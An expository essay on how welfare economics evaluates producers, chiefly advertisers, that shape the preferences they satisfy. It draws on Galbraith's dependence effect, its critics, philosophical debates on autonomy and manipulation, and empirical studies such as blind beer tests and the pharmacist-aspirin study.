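# Endogenous preferences and welfare evaluation when producers shape wants

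## The problem of judging a producer by the wants it has shaped

Welfare economics studies whether a policy, market or firm leaves people better or worse off. Its usual test is preference satisfaction, under which people gain when they get more of what they want. By this test, a producer serves people well when it supplies what they want at a price they are glad to pay. The test is problematic when preferences are endogenous, meaning that they depend on the policy, market or producer being evaluated. For example, a firm may satisfy a want that its own advertising created. Counting that satisfaction in the firm's favour is circular unless someone gives a reason for counting it.

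Economists have long known of this difficulty. In 1934 Frank Knight complained of the market's tendency "to produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants". Steedman quotes the remark in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* and is disappointed that, nearly eighty years later, sellers' persuasion still had no central place in the standard analysis of exchange. John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants depend on the process that satisfies them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) extends the worry to AI systems that shape the preferences they observe.

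### How economists usually measure a gain

In the simplest sense, a preference is a ranking. For example, someone who chooses tea when coffee is also available prefers tea. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, uses the word more broadly to mean the reasons for a person's actions other than her beliefs and capacities, which include values, habits and addictions as well as tastes.

Preference rankings cannot be added across people, so economists convert them into money. A person's willingness to pay is the most she would give for a thing rather than go without it. Ordering potential buyers from highest to lowest willingness to pay gives a demand curve, which shows how many units people will buy at each price. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they did pay. Profit is the firm's revenue minus its costs. Total welfare is consumer surplus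 plus profit. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, writes it as profit plus the area under the demand curve and above the price.

Suppose a monopolist, a firm without competitors, makes a product at a cost of 2 per unit. Demand is Q = 10 − P, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Nobody buys at a price of 10, and each reduction of 1 brings in one more buyer. The firm's profit is (P − 2)(10 − P), which is greatest at a price of 6, halfway between 2 and 10. The firm sells 4 units and earns 4 on each, for a profit of 16. Consumer surplus is the triangle between the demand curve and the price, ½ × 4 × 4 = 8. Equivalently, four buyers who would have paid 9.5, 8.5, 7.5 and 6.5 each pay 6, which leaves them with 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, a total of 8. Total welfare is 16 + 8 = 24.

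If tastes are fixed, these figures can be used to judge the firm. At a price of 2 it would sell 8 units and make no profit, and consumer surplus would be ½ × 8 × 8 = 32. Monopoly pricing reduces total surplus by 8, because people who would pay more than the product costs to make but less than 6 don't buy it. The method can be criticized for ignoring who is rich and who is poor, but the comparison is well defined because the same demand curve is used to measure both outcomes.

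Inferring welfare from purchases assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer and that willingness to pay indicates what they prefer. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the idea that welfare simply is preference satisfaction, since people do not always pursue their own interests and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. They still defend economists' use of preferences to evaluate welfare, on the grounds that preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. That seems a fair defence of valuing bread or bus journeys by what people will pay. It is weaker where the seller has influenced the buyers' judgement, because the evaluator must then also find out whether the buyers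 are still good judges.

### What happens when the demand curve moves

Suppose the monopolist now advertises and demand shifts to Q = 12 − P. The most profitable price rises to 7, the firm sells 5 units, and consumer surplus rises from 8 to ½ × 5 × 5 = 12.5. Profit before advertising costs rises from 16 to 25. An evaluator who repeated the earlier calculation would conclude that buyers had gained from a campaign that raised the price they pay.

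Suppose that the firm had advertised but had kept its price at 6 and made the same four units for the same four buyers. Those buyers would now pay up to 11.5, 10.5, 9.5 and 8.5. Their measured surplus would be 16, double the old figure, though the same people hold the same goods and have paid the same price for them. The whole increase comes from the advertising's effect on the valuations used to measure surplus. Anyone who credits the firm with the extra 8 has assumed that this change in valuations is a benefit, which was the question to be answered.

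Better sales data would not help, because willingness to pay reflects the difference between having a product and going without it. Advertising can raise it by making the product more enjoyable or by making its absence harder to bear. Suppose that people enjoy the product as much as before, but that everyone who lacks it now feels a loss worth 2. Demand still shifts to Q = 12 − P and measured consumer surplus still rises to 12.5, but every consumer is worse off. The original four buyers each pay 1 more for the same enjoyment. A fifth person, who valued the product at 5.5, now pays 7 for it to avoid the discomfort of not having it. Those who still do not buy are worse off by 2. This is an extreme case, and real advertising may seldom work this way, but the firm's sales figures could not distinguish it from advertising that made the product more enjoyable.

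Bagwell makes a related point about Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner's 1954 model of how much a monopolist should spend on advertising, given how strongly demand responds to it. The model does not explain why consumers respond. That does not matter for predicting the firm's advertising budget, but Bagwell concludes that the model is not yet suitable for judging whether the advertising is good for society.

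Something similar happens with real products. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Afterwards they valued it less. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, the payment that users would accept for deactivating it fell by 14%. Allcott and colleagues suggest that traditional metrics may therefore overstate consumer surplus, although in an earlier abstract of the study they noted that the valuations still implied a substantial surplus. The experiment is good evidence that using the product affects the value people put on it, but choosing between the two valuations takes a further argument. Habit may have inflated the valuation before the break, or the break may have dulled a genuine taste.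 People may also just have learned what four weeks without Facebook are like, in which case their information improved and their tastes stayed the same.

The difficulty arises even without a persuasive seller. A cost-of-living index tracks how much more a household must spend, as prices change, to stay equally well off. Martin (2021), in *Revisiting Taste Change in Cost-of-Living Measurement*, a working paper of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, explains that a consumer price index typically evaluates price changes at a given set of preferences. Someone must therefore choose which period's preferences to use. Using retail scanner data on food and drink, Martin found that indexes based on current tastes came out higher than indexes based on earlier ones. An index that also included the welfare effects of the change in taste would need stronger assumptions. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare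 and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, use data from the Covid-19 recession and similarly warn that when tastes shift, real consumption and real GDP, calculated in the usual way, are unreliable measures of welfare.

### Exogenous and endogenous preferences

Textbook welfare economics avoids this problem by treating preferences as exogenous, meaning that they don't depend on whatever is being evaluated. Bowles finds the assumption in Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to each other. Taken strictly, the assumption makes advertising a puzzle. Bagwell observes that consumers with fixed preferences over products and perfect information about prices and qualities have no reason to respond to it, and he gives this as one reason nineteenth-century economists said so little about advertising.

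Milton Friedman defended taking wants as given as a division of labour, in a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. Psychologists study how wants form, and economists trace the consequences of whatever wants there are. Friedman added that the abstraction has to be justified by the insight and predictions it yields. It very likely is justified for predicting next month's bread sales. But if a firm has altered people's wants, an economist who takes the new wants as given when evaluating welfare implicitly decides in their favour, rather than leaving the question to psychologists. Albert and Hahnel accept Friedman's test and reply that comparing the welfare properties of economic systems depends on an account of how preferences form. Bowles goes further and thinks that economists who ignore endogeneity can neither predict accurately nor evaluate coherently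 when a policy affects preferences.

Nearly every adult taste was shaped by something, but this alone does not make welfare economics impossible, because the same preference can be exogenous to one evaluation and endogenous to another. A liking for rye bread acquired in childhood is exogenous to an assessment of this year's bread tax but endogenous to an assessment of the upbringing that instilled it.

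Behaviour can also change without a change in preferences. If the monopolist lowered its price from 6 to 5, a fifth customer would buy, but the market would only have moved along the same demand curve. Bowles separates the effect of incentives on what people do from the effect of an institution on what they want. He identifies the second effect by its persistence, meaning that a preference acquired in one setting goes on to explain what people do in others.

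### Influence, content and standard

Arguments about advertising often conflate three questions: whether the producer influenced people, what it changed in them, and which preferences one should use to judge the result.

An advertiser influences demand only if its advertising causes demand to change. Demand might have risen from 10 − P to 12 − P because incomes grew or a substitute became scarce, in which case the advertiser would deserve neither praise nor blame.

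Even if the campaign did cause the shift in demand, we can't tell from the shift alone whether people learned that the product exists or came to care about something they hadn't cared about before. Steedman distinguishes giving people true information about what a product offers from changing what they want products to offer. Both alter what people buy, but he doubts that they are ethically equivalent. For example, someone who buys a coat after learning that it is waterproof already wanted to stay dry.

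The evaluator must still choose which preferences to judge by, a normative choice that evidence about causes cannot settle. There are three main candidates. The earlier-tastes standard judges the situations before and after the influence by the preferences people had before it, the later-tastes standard judges both by the preferences they had after it, and the moving standard judges each situation by the preferences people had in it. The rise in consumer surplus from 8 to 12.5 came from the moving standard, which the evaluator had adopted without noticing.

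Sometimes it makes no difference whether buyers' welfare is judged by their earlier or later tastes. Steedman describes a seller who gives up some of his own goods to pay for promotion, which shifts the terms of exchange in his favour. He ends up consuming more of both goods in the economy, while the buyers consume less of both. The buyers are worse off by their earlier tastes, their later tastes, and any other tastes for which more is better than less.

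In other cases the choice of standard can reverse the verdict. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, hold the standard fixed and find that the market supplies too much taste-changing advertising, even when they judge by the later tastes and count the monopolist's profits as a benefit. Bagwell points out that they assume the advertising raises the price. He also shows that on the moving standard a monopolist may advertise too little, because buyers value the units they would have bought anyway more highly and the firm cannot capture all of that extra value. Bagwell rests this approach on cases in which advertising informs people or lends the product a prestige they already cared about. In those cases the extra value is plausibly real. Where advertising has changed the tastes themselves, a defender of the moving standard has to explain how one can subtract a surplus measured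 by one set of preferences from a surplus measured by another.

An evaluator therefore first decides whether the origin of a want matters, then establishes what the producer changed and how much of the demand is new rather than taken from rivals. The next steps are to work out the gains and losses under each standard and to choose a standard. The options include judging by people's corrected preferences, their opportunities, or their feelings.

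## Decide whether the origin of a want matters

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) used his argument about created wants against economists who defended ever-higher output on the ground that people's wants stay urgent however much they already have. He thought their claim contrary to common sense, but nobody can say for certain that hunger hurts a poor man more than envy of a neighbour's new car hurts a rich one. He therefore conceded that he could not disprove the claim and asked instead where the wants came from.

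### How production can create the wants it satisfies

Economists justify higher production by pointing to the wants it satisfies, which assumes that people would have those wants even without the production. Galbraith argued that production in a rich society increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, and that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He formally concluded only that economists can no longer assume that welfare is greater when output is higher all round, because it may be the same.

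Production can create wants without anyone intending it. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, so every increase in consumption creates new wants. Galbraith cites John Maynard Keynes, who thought the need to keep up with other people might be insatiable because it rises with the general level of consumption. Firms also create wants deliberately, through advertising and salesmanship, and Galbraith thinks the central function of both is to create new desires. As evidence, he mentions a broad relationship between what firms spend on making consumer goods and what they spend on making people want them. This is weak evidence because the same relationship would appear if firms with more to sell spent more on announcing it.

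Galbraith illustrates the argument with a man whom demons assail every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons come uninvited, we have every reason to applaud his search for goods that will quiet them. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them stir them up further, he might wonder whether the solution is more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith also imagines a humanitarian who begs passers-by for money for hospital beds but refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full.

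Both illustrations depend on the comparison being made. Once a pedestrian is lying in the road, a hospital bed is a great benefit to him. But to judge whether the doctor has done the town any good, one has to compare it with a town in which nobody knocked the pedestrian over, and by that comparison the bed at best makes up for some of the harm. Similarly, to evaluate a firm that makes people want a product and then sells it to them, one has to ask how they would have fared if it had done neither.

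Galbraith does not distinguish three claims here, that extra output becomes less urgent as a society grows richer, that satisfying a want one has created yields no net gain, and that a contrived want is not the person's own. His own examples show that they are separate. The injured pedestrians urgently need their hospital beds, even though the doctor brings the town no net gain. Galbraith would also applaud satisfying the wants of the man with uninvited demons, although those wants are hardly his own. That approval is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the chapter that urgent wants must be "original with" the person who has them.

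### Acquired tastes and competing producers

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed with Galbraith that people would not want the amenities of civilization if they did not live among others who provide them, but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He argued that innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, so if only innate wants were important, the whole of human culture would be unimportant. His main example was literature. Nobody had an independent desire for literature before writers produced any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow did not originate with him. Schools try to instil such tastes and even employ writers to help. By Galbraith's reasoning, Hayek said, a pupil's acquired taste for poetry would have no value.

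A reviewer of *The Affluent Society* had made a similar objection in 1958. At eighteen, the reviewer had no innate want for opera or painting, but acquired one from outside influences and gained much contentment from it. Advertising had contrived the demand for cookers, refrigerators and washing machines, but these appliances reduced drudgery and gave people more leisure. The reviewer added that governments had to run publicity campaigns for immunization against typhoid and diphtheria because spontaneous demand was weak.

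Hayek's other objection is that Galbraith moves from saying that producers influence wants to implying that they control them, with phrases such as "production creates the wants". Every producer tries to influence consumers, but its success also depends on its competitors and on much else. Producers together are one part of the environment in which people form their tastes, and each consumer still chooses among all the competing offers. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, but he denies that any producer can.

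These objections largely succeed on the question of urgency. Galbraith observed that a hungry man never has to be told that he needs food, and inferred that wants advertising can create are not very urgent. Immunization is a clear counterexample, because parents may need a publicity campaign before they ask for a vaccine that could save their child's life. Hayek adds that people who spend unwisely may still have important needs. He recalls Europeans who went short of food to keep up a genteel appearance, which did not show that they had more income than they could use.

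As the 1958 reviewer pointed out, however, Galbraith did not need the inference from origins to defend his claim about urgency. Extra goods may matter less to people who already have plenty, wherever their wants come from. The economist Murray Rothbard attacks this simpler version in *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*, which the Mises Institute publishes as part of his treatise *Man, Economy, and State*. He accepts that each addition to income is worth less than the one before but points out that it is still worth something. People still work for their last $1,000 and would gladly take another, which is good evidence that they are not satiated. It does not show that having the wants makes them better off, because people will also work for things that a firm has taught them to want.

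Hayek's examples also show that a desire can be a person's own even if it began outside him, since otherwise hardly any of our tastes would be our own. The examples leave open whether some ways of giving people desires are worse than others. A teacher who reads Trollope aloud and a salesman who plays on a customer's fear of loneliness both create wants, but one can object to the salesman's method without objecting to acquired tastes in general.

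The claim that satisfying a created want brings no net gain is harder to refute in this way, because it depends on how the person would have fared without either the want or the product, not on whether the want is innate. Literature does show that the claim is not always true. Hayek presumably did not miss Trollope's novels before he read them, and reading them gave him a pleasure he would not otherwise have had. But satisfying other created wants brings no such gain. Suppose a man is content with his three-year-old car until advertisements make it look shabby, and he then buys a new one, which drives no better, to feel content again. He is only as content as he was before the advertisements, and he has paid for a car. Galbraith describes production of this sort as filling "a void that it has itself created".

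Sales figures look the same for the novel and the car, so an evaluator needs further evidence before counting the satisfaction of a created want as a gain. The example of literature does not affect this part of Galbraith's argument. This claim is weaker than saying that there is never a gain, but his formal conclusion requires nothing stronger.

Competition does not remove the problem either. If ten carmakers all run advertisements that make last year's models look dated, no single firm determines what a household buys, and the household has a real choice among ten offers. Together, though, the firms may still have made people less content with the cars they own. Whether advertising has this effect on a whole market is an empirical question, but it could happen even though producers act separately. Hayek expects the example of other consumers to offset the pressure from any one producer.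 But he also says that consumers whom producers have persuaded go on to influence the rest, in which case their example would spread the new want by the passive route that Galbraith described.

Rothbard also complains, fairly it seems, that Galbraith offers no standard for telling created wants from legitimate ones and overlooks the wants that governments create. Galbraith hoped to shift resources from private goods to public services, including education that would raise people's cultural demands. But if a car firm cannot take credit for satisfying a want merely because the want exists, a ministry that promotes opera cannot take credit merely because people then attend.

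### The revised sequence

In *The New Industrial State* (1967), Galbraith moved from consumer goods in general to the large corporation. According to *The Economics of John Kenneth Galbraith*, he used the term "accepted sequence" for the conventional picture, in which industry wholly serves the individual consumer. He contrasted this with a "revised sequence", in which large firms manage demand for their products. The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic We Live In* explains that consumers' preferences come first in the accepted sequence. Firms offer their products to the public, sell what they can, discount the rest and consider how to do better next time. In the revised sequence, large firms begin with the design and technology of a new product, see what is possible, do market research and decide what they like before they turn to the public.

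Firms have a reason to work in this order, because a corporation that has to plan production well ahead cannot easily leave its sales to chance. The New York Review of Books, reviewing the book, described advertising as a way to make demand reliable and loyal enough to plan on. This gives firms a motive for creating wants, which the 1958 chapter's account of the dependence effect lacked. It also weakens Rothbard's argument that firms would not pay for market research if they could simply create the wants they needed. A firm might use such research to find out which of its proposed products people would most easily learn to want.

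The revised sequence is a stronger claim about control than the dependence effect requires, and it is easier to test. Galbraith wrote that General Motors, which produced about half of all American cars, set the current fashion with its designs rather than reflecting it. The economist David Henderson replies, in his Econlib biography of Galbraith, that the company's share of the US market had fallen to less than half its old level by 2005, and that even the largest firms lose money when they make things consumers don't want. This counts heavily against the idea that a giant firm can secure its own sales, and it supports Hayek's distinction between influence and determination. It has less bearing on the dependence effect. Drivers who switched from General Motors to a rival were still buying cars, so we can't tell from the company's lost share whether the industry as a whole had increased the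 want for new ones.

### Whose desire is it?

Philosophers have mostly pursued the claim about ownership, asking whether persuasive advertising violates people's autonomy, their capacity to govern themselves. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, begins from Hayek's point. Arrington imagines that a television commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a hair dye, makes him want to look young again. The commercial caused that desire, but something also caused his liking for Erik Satie's music, and he regards that liking as truly his own. Whether a desire came from outside is therefore the wrong test of whether it is his.

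Arrington instead uses a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a desire for some object or activity, such as a cigarette or a walk. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. A kleptomaniac who wants to steal but seeks treatment to be rid of the urge has a first-order desire that he disowns. When a person wants to keep and fulfil a desire, it is his own, whatever caused it. Arrington thinks that people accept most of the desires advertising gives them in this way. As evidence, he says that he often buys the same product again without regret, and that when he stops, it is usually because the desire has faded rather than because he has rejected it.

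Arrington also denies that advertisers control people. He holds that someone controls another person's behaviour only if he intends that behaviour, his intention causes it, and he means to ensure that every necessary condition for it holds. Advertisers usually rely on desires that people already have, such as those for youth, power or adventure, and link them to a particular product. He therefore thinks that advertisers influence consumers much as a teacher influences students, who may accept or reject what they hear. He allows that advertising sometimes produces compulsive buying, as when a man buys a sports car knowing that his family will go hungry as a result, but he believes such cases are uncommon.

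Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, applies the same tests and reaches the opposite conclusion. He points out that many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. If an advertiser makes someone want cosmetics by linking them to an unconscious longing for adventure, that want conflicts with the second-order desire, even if the buyer is otherwise happy to have it. Crisp thinks repeat purchases prove nothing, because people who do not know where a desire came from cannot try to resist it, and they would keep buying if the advertising had worked very well.

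Crisp also rejects Arrington's definition of control. An evil genius could use electrodes to make a man dance a jig by forging a link in the man's brain between dancing and his existing desire for power. By Arrington's definition, the genius would not be in control because he did not create that desire, which seems wrong. Crisp suggests that one person controls another by causing them to act for reasons they could not accept as good ones. A student can learn that her education gave her a belief and still hold it, but a victim of brainwashing could not keep his beliefs if he accepted the true explanation of them.

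This is a better test than repeat purchase or the presence of an outside cause, but Crisp applies it too widely. His starkest example, which Arrington repeats, is a New Jersey cinema that supposedly increased its ice cream sales sharply by flashing advertisements too briefly for the audience to notice. Aylsworth (2022), in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, notes that no attempt to replicate the result has succeeded and that the study was apparently a hoax. Most advertising is visible, and people usually know what it is for. It may still influence them in ways they do not notice, but somebody has to show this for the advertisement in question, and showing that it was persuasive is not enough.

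Aylsworth also thinks a blanket objection to manipulation would rule out too much. In one of his examples, Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking and asks a hypnotist to change her desires by whatever means will work. The hypnotist bypasses her reasoning, but with her approval, and it would be odd to say he had violated her autonomy. Aylsworth prefers a test John Christman proposed in 1991, based on how a desire developed. The person must not have resisted its development, or must be such that she would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. By this standard, Samantha's desire is her own. Aylsworth thinks most manipulative advertising would fail the test, because few people would accept a company's profit as a good reason for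 altering what they want.

Passing the test does not settle whether the producer has made anyone better off. The man with the three-year-old car may learn how the advertisements worked on him and still want the new model. His desire would then be his own, but he might be no better off than if he had never seen the advertisements. Conversely, someone may benefit from a desire that she would disown, and Crisp argues that her loss of autonomy is still bad. He thinks few people would let somebody else run their lives, even in return for far more of everything else they value. An evaluator therefore has to consider separately whether the desire is the person's own and whether the producer has made that person better off.

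A greater difficulty is that the same influence may produce both a desire and the approval of it. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Advertising*, gives the example of a cult member who wants to move to the cult's compound and is glad that she wants to. Under Frankfurt's distinction alone, the desire would count as hers. Christman's test gives a better answer if she would reject the cult leader's methods on rational reflection. But a thorough enough leader might teach her to approve of the methods too. Richard Lippke made a related objection to Arrington in 1989. If advertising leads people to accept a consumer way of life as a whole, their approval of each particular purchase is to be expected, and an evaluator can learn little from it.

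Christman's conditions exclude approval that depends on impaired reflection, but somebody has to judge what counts as impairment. If the evaluator decides, the result no longer rests on the person's endorsement alone. Crisp, for example, suggests that when people say they do not mind manipulation, their not minding may be "itself evidence of profound manipulation". This may sometimes be true, but if objecting to advertising and not objecting to it both show that it manipulates people, then nothing consumers say could count in the advertiser's favour.

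The philosopher Andrew Sneddon would judge autonomy by whether people can re-examine their whole idea of a good life, rather than by their particular desires. He thinks consumer culture weakens this capacity. According to Aylsworth, Anne Cunningham objected in 2003 that only the few who reflect on life's deepest questions would then count as autonomous, and that the standard would count against a committed Catholic as much as a committed shopper. Aylsworth replies that people may need only the capacity for such reflection, and that they can have it to different degrees. This makes the standard less demanding but does not provide a way to measure how much a given advertiser has weakened the capacity.

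A more practical check is to ask people again after a period away from the influence, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook users. If people still endorse a desire after a month without the product or its advertising, that endorsement deserves more weight than their earlier one. The check works best for a single product that people can give up for a while. It helps little with the general consumer outlook that worried Lippke, which nobody can easily escape for a month.

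## Identify what the producer changed: beliefs, tastes or the product itself

When advertising shifts the monopolist's demand from Q = 10 − P to Q = 12 − P, buyers may have learned something about the product, they may have come to care about something new, or the campaign may have given the product an image they enjoy. Economists have built a theory of advertising on each possibility. Bagwell calls these theories the informative, persuasive and complementary views, and they lead to very different conclusions about prices and welfare.

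### What each view predicts

The persuasive view, which dominated economists' writing in the first half of the twentieth century, holds that advertising alters tastes and attaches buyers to brands that may differ little from their rivals. Demand becomes less elastic, meaning that buyers respond less to price. On the original demand curve, a monopolist charging 6 would lose about 1.5% of its sales by raising its price 1%. After the shift to Q = 12 − P, it would lose only about 1%, so it raises its price to 7. Brand loyalty also makes it expensive for new firms to win customers. Advocates therefore expect advertising to leave people paying more for products that serve them no better.

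The informative view took hold in the 1960s, largely through economists associated with the University of Chicago. Finding out which products exist and what they cost takes time, and advertising saves some of it. Buyers who can easily compare offers respond more to price. Suppose advertising makes comparison easier and changes demand to Q = 16 − 2P. At a price of 6 the monopolist would still sell 4 units, but a 1% price rise would now cut its sales by about 3%. Its most profitable price falls to 5, and it sells 6 units. New firms can also use advertising to announce themselves. Such advertising tends to lower prices and benefit consumers.

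In the 1970s Phillip Nelson extended the informative view to advertisements that contain hardly any facts. He argued that efficient firms gain most from extra customers, and that sellers of good products gain most from reminding people of a previous purchase. Heavy advertising would then be evidence of a good buy, whatever its content. Richard Schmalensee objected that if poor products are cheaper to make, their sellers may profit most from extra sales.

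On the complementary view, people's tastes stay the same and they consume the advertising together with the product. For example, advertising may make a watch more prestigious to wear. Demand rises and the price may rise too, but buyers get something extra for their money. Bagwell notes that this view's predictions are often weak because they depend on assumptions about preferences that nobody can observe.

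Prices alone will not show which view is right, because useful information can raise demand and prices just as a change of taste can. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016), in *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets*, simulated a ban on advertising potato chips and found that firms would respond by lowering prices. This is consistent with the persuasive view, but also with advertising that had told people something they valued about the chips.

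### Redescribing a change of taste

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue against Galbraith that economists need not suppose that advertising changes tastes. In their theory, people ultimately want things such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music, which they produce for themselves from the goods they buy, their time and their knowledge. Someone who listens to more music every year may have become better at listening, so that each hour yields more enjoyment, without acquiring a stronger taste for music.

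They treat advertising similarly. Let X be the quantity of a product that a household buys and Z the quantity of what it really wants, such as prestige. Then Z = g(A) × X, where g(A) is the amount of prestige each unit of the product provides when the firm advertises at level A. If the product's price is p, a unit of prestige costs p/g(A). Suppose a brooch costs 60 and provides one unit of prestige. If advertising raises this to one and a half units, a unit of prestige costs 40, and the household may buy more brooches. An observer would see demand for brooches rise, but the household's taste for prestige would not have changed.

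Stigler and Becker acknowledge that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable, and ask to be judged by whether the assumption helps economists explain behaviour. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the extra prestige is real, because advertising raises demand if the household believes, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from each brooch. But whether the prestige is real is crucial for welfare, because if the brooch impresses nobody, its owner still pays 60 for each unit of prestige while thinking she pays 40.

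They also assume, for simplicity, that a firm's advertising does not reduce the value of competing products. This leaves out cases like the man whose three-year-old car came to look shabby. His loss is no smaller if we say that his taste for a car he can be proud of never changed and that the advertisements reduced the pride he got from the old one.

*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) can describe his loss more easily because it puts advertising directly into the utility function, which represents a person's preferences. Utility is U(A, X, Y), where A is advertising, X the advertised product and Y everything else. Advertising raises demand when more of A makes an extra unit of X more valuable. Bagwell explains that A may itself be a good, which raises utility, or a bad, which lowers it.

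Advertising can make a product more enjoyable or make going without it more painful. People's willingness to pay for the product can't show which happened, but their willingness to pay for the advertising itself might. Quiggin (2006) makes this point in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* and notes that commentators on the theory tend to focus on advertising that improves the product. People would pay for advertising if it were a good, but they have to be paid or forced to consume a bad. Quiggin concludes that most of what we think of as advertising is a bad.

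This test is useful, but Quiggin draws his conclusion a little too quickly. A viewer might demand compensation for thirty seconds of boredom even if the advertisement made the product more enjoyable afterwards. She might also demand too little if she did not foresee how discontented the advertisement would leave her. And some people receive no compensation at all. Bagwell gives the example of people on the street who can't avoid an objectionable advertisement on a passing bus.

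Becker and Murphy's theory would solve the problem of changing tastes by comparing life with and without the advertising on a single scale, but purchases cannot establish that scale. Suppose that a person's tastes really do change, from U₀ without the advertising to U₁ with it. One can still define a single, stable function that equals U₀ when there is no advertising and U₁ when there is, and this description predicts the same purchases. Adding 10 to every value of U₁ would not change the purchases either, because a person who has seen the advertising compares products only by U₁, but it could change the assessment of the campaign from harmful to beneficial.

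The evaluator could use what she would pay to see or avoid the campaign to decide how much to add. But that amount might change once the campaign has changed her tastes, and the evaluator would again have to choose between her earlier and later tastes. The redescription therefore leaves the welfare question open, although it makes clearer what the evaluator needs to find out.

### Comparing new buyers with experienced ones

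Sorting advertisements by their content cannot replace evidence of how people respond to them. Stigler and Becker point out that a simple true statement, such as an offer of a genuine dollar bill for ten cents, can be highly persuasive, and that even a bizarre boast contains some information.

Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, compared how advertisements for a new brand of yogurt affected people who had already tried it and people who had not. Product information should mainly affect people who have never tried the brand, since the others already know what it is like, while prestige should affect both groups. A presentation of the same title by Adamopoulos describes the data, which link 2,000 households' purchases of the brand, Yoplait 150, to the television advertisements they received in two areas from 1986 to 1988. Ackerberg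 found that the advertisements mainly affected inexperienced buyers. Ackerberg (2003), in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets*, modelled how people learn about a brand by consuming it, and again concluded that the advertising worked primarily by informing them.

This is good evidence against a lasting prestige effect for that yogurt. It does not show that the advertisements were accurate, because a false claim about flavour would also work best on people who had never tasted the product. Buyers also cannot learn everything from experience, since someone may eat a yogurt every morning for years without finding out whether it is good for her heart. The method also suits a new, inexpensive food better than an established perfume brand, which nearly everyone already has an impression of.

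### Comparing experts with everyone else

Where experience teaches buyers little, researchers can look at what experts buy. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same active ingredient and dosage. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied why people paid the difference. They combined American households' purchase records from 2004 to 2011 with surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. They compared shoppers at the same chain, in the same area and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics.

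The average household chose national brands for 26% of its headache remedies, compared with only 9% for pharmacists. Shoppers who could identify the active ingredient in all five brands on the survey were 19 percentage points more likely to buy a store brand than those who could identify none. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed that store brands were just as safe, a college education or a health-care job made little further difference. This suggests that pharmacists' knowledge, rather than some other trait they share, accounts for most of the gap.

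If so, many buyers of national brands are making a mistake, and the evaluator can measure their loss without choosing between old and new tastes. Suppose a shopper thinks Bayer is worth $5 more to her than the store brand, when its real advantages, such as better packaging, are worth $1. If she pays $4.30 extra for it, she loses $3.30. She wanted headache relief before she saw any advertising and still does, so correcting her belief makes her better off by both her earlier and later tastes. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and physicians do, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain the equivalent of 4% of their spending on these remedies.

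The estimate depends on the assumption that a national brand is really worth the same to experts and to other people. A familiar box may comfort a worried parent more than it comforts a pharmacist. The authors also recognize that believing in a brand may make its tablets work better, in which case correcting the belief could make them less effective. The study does not establish where the mistaken beliefs came from. Knowledge seemed to make more difference in health categories with heavier advertising, but the authors describe this evidence as only suggestive.

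### Hiding the label

A blind test shows whether a preference depends on the product itself or on knowing its brand. In a 1964 experiment, Allison and Uhl had people drink five well-known brands of beer with and without labels. The drinkers rated the same beers differently in the two conditions. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite the experiment among studies in which people could not tell national brands apart, but they note that there are exceptions.

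If a drinker no longer prefers her favourite beer when its label is removed, she probably doesn't choose it for its flavour alone. She may wrongly believe that it tastes better, but she may instead enjoy drinking a brand with a certain image, or the label may even change how the beer tastes to her.

*Strange Brew*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments in which Lee, Frederick and Ariely found evidence of such a change. They gave people beer containing balsamic vinegar and told some about the vinegar before they tasted the beer, some afterwards and some not at all. Only those told beforehand judged the beer differently from those who were never told. If the information had affected only people's opinion of vinegar in beer, it should have had much the same effect whenever they received it, so it had apparently changed their experience of drinking the beer. A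 brand name that works this way improves the beer for people who can see the label, as the complementary view would predict.

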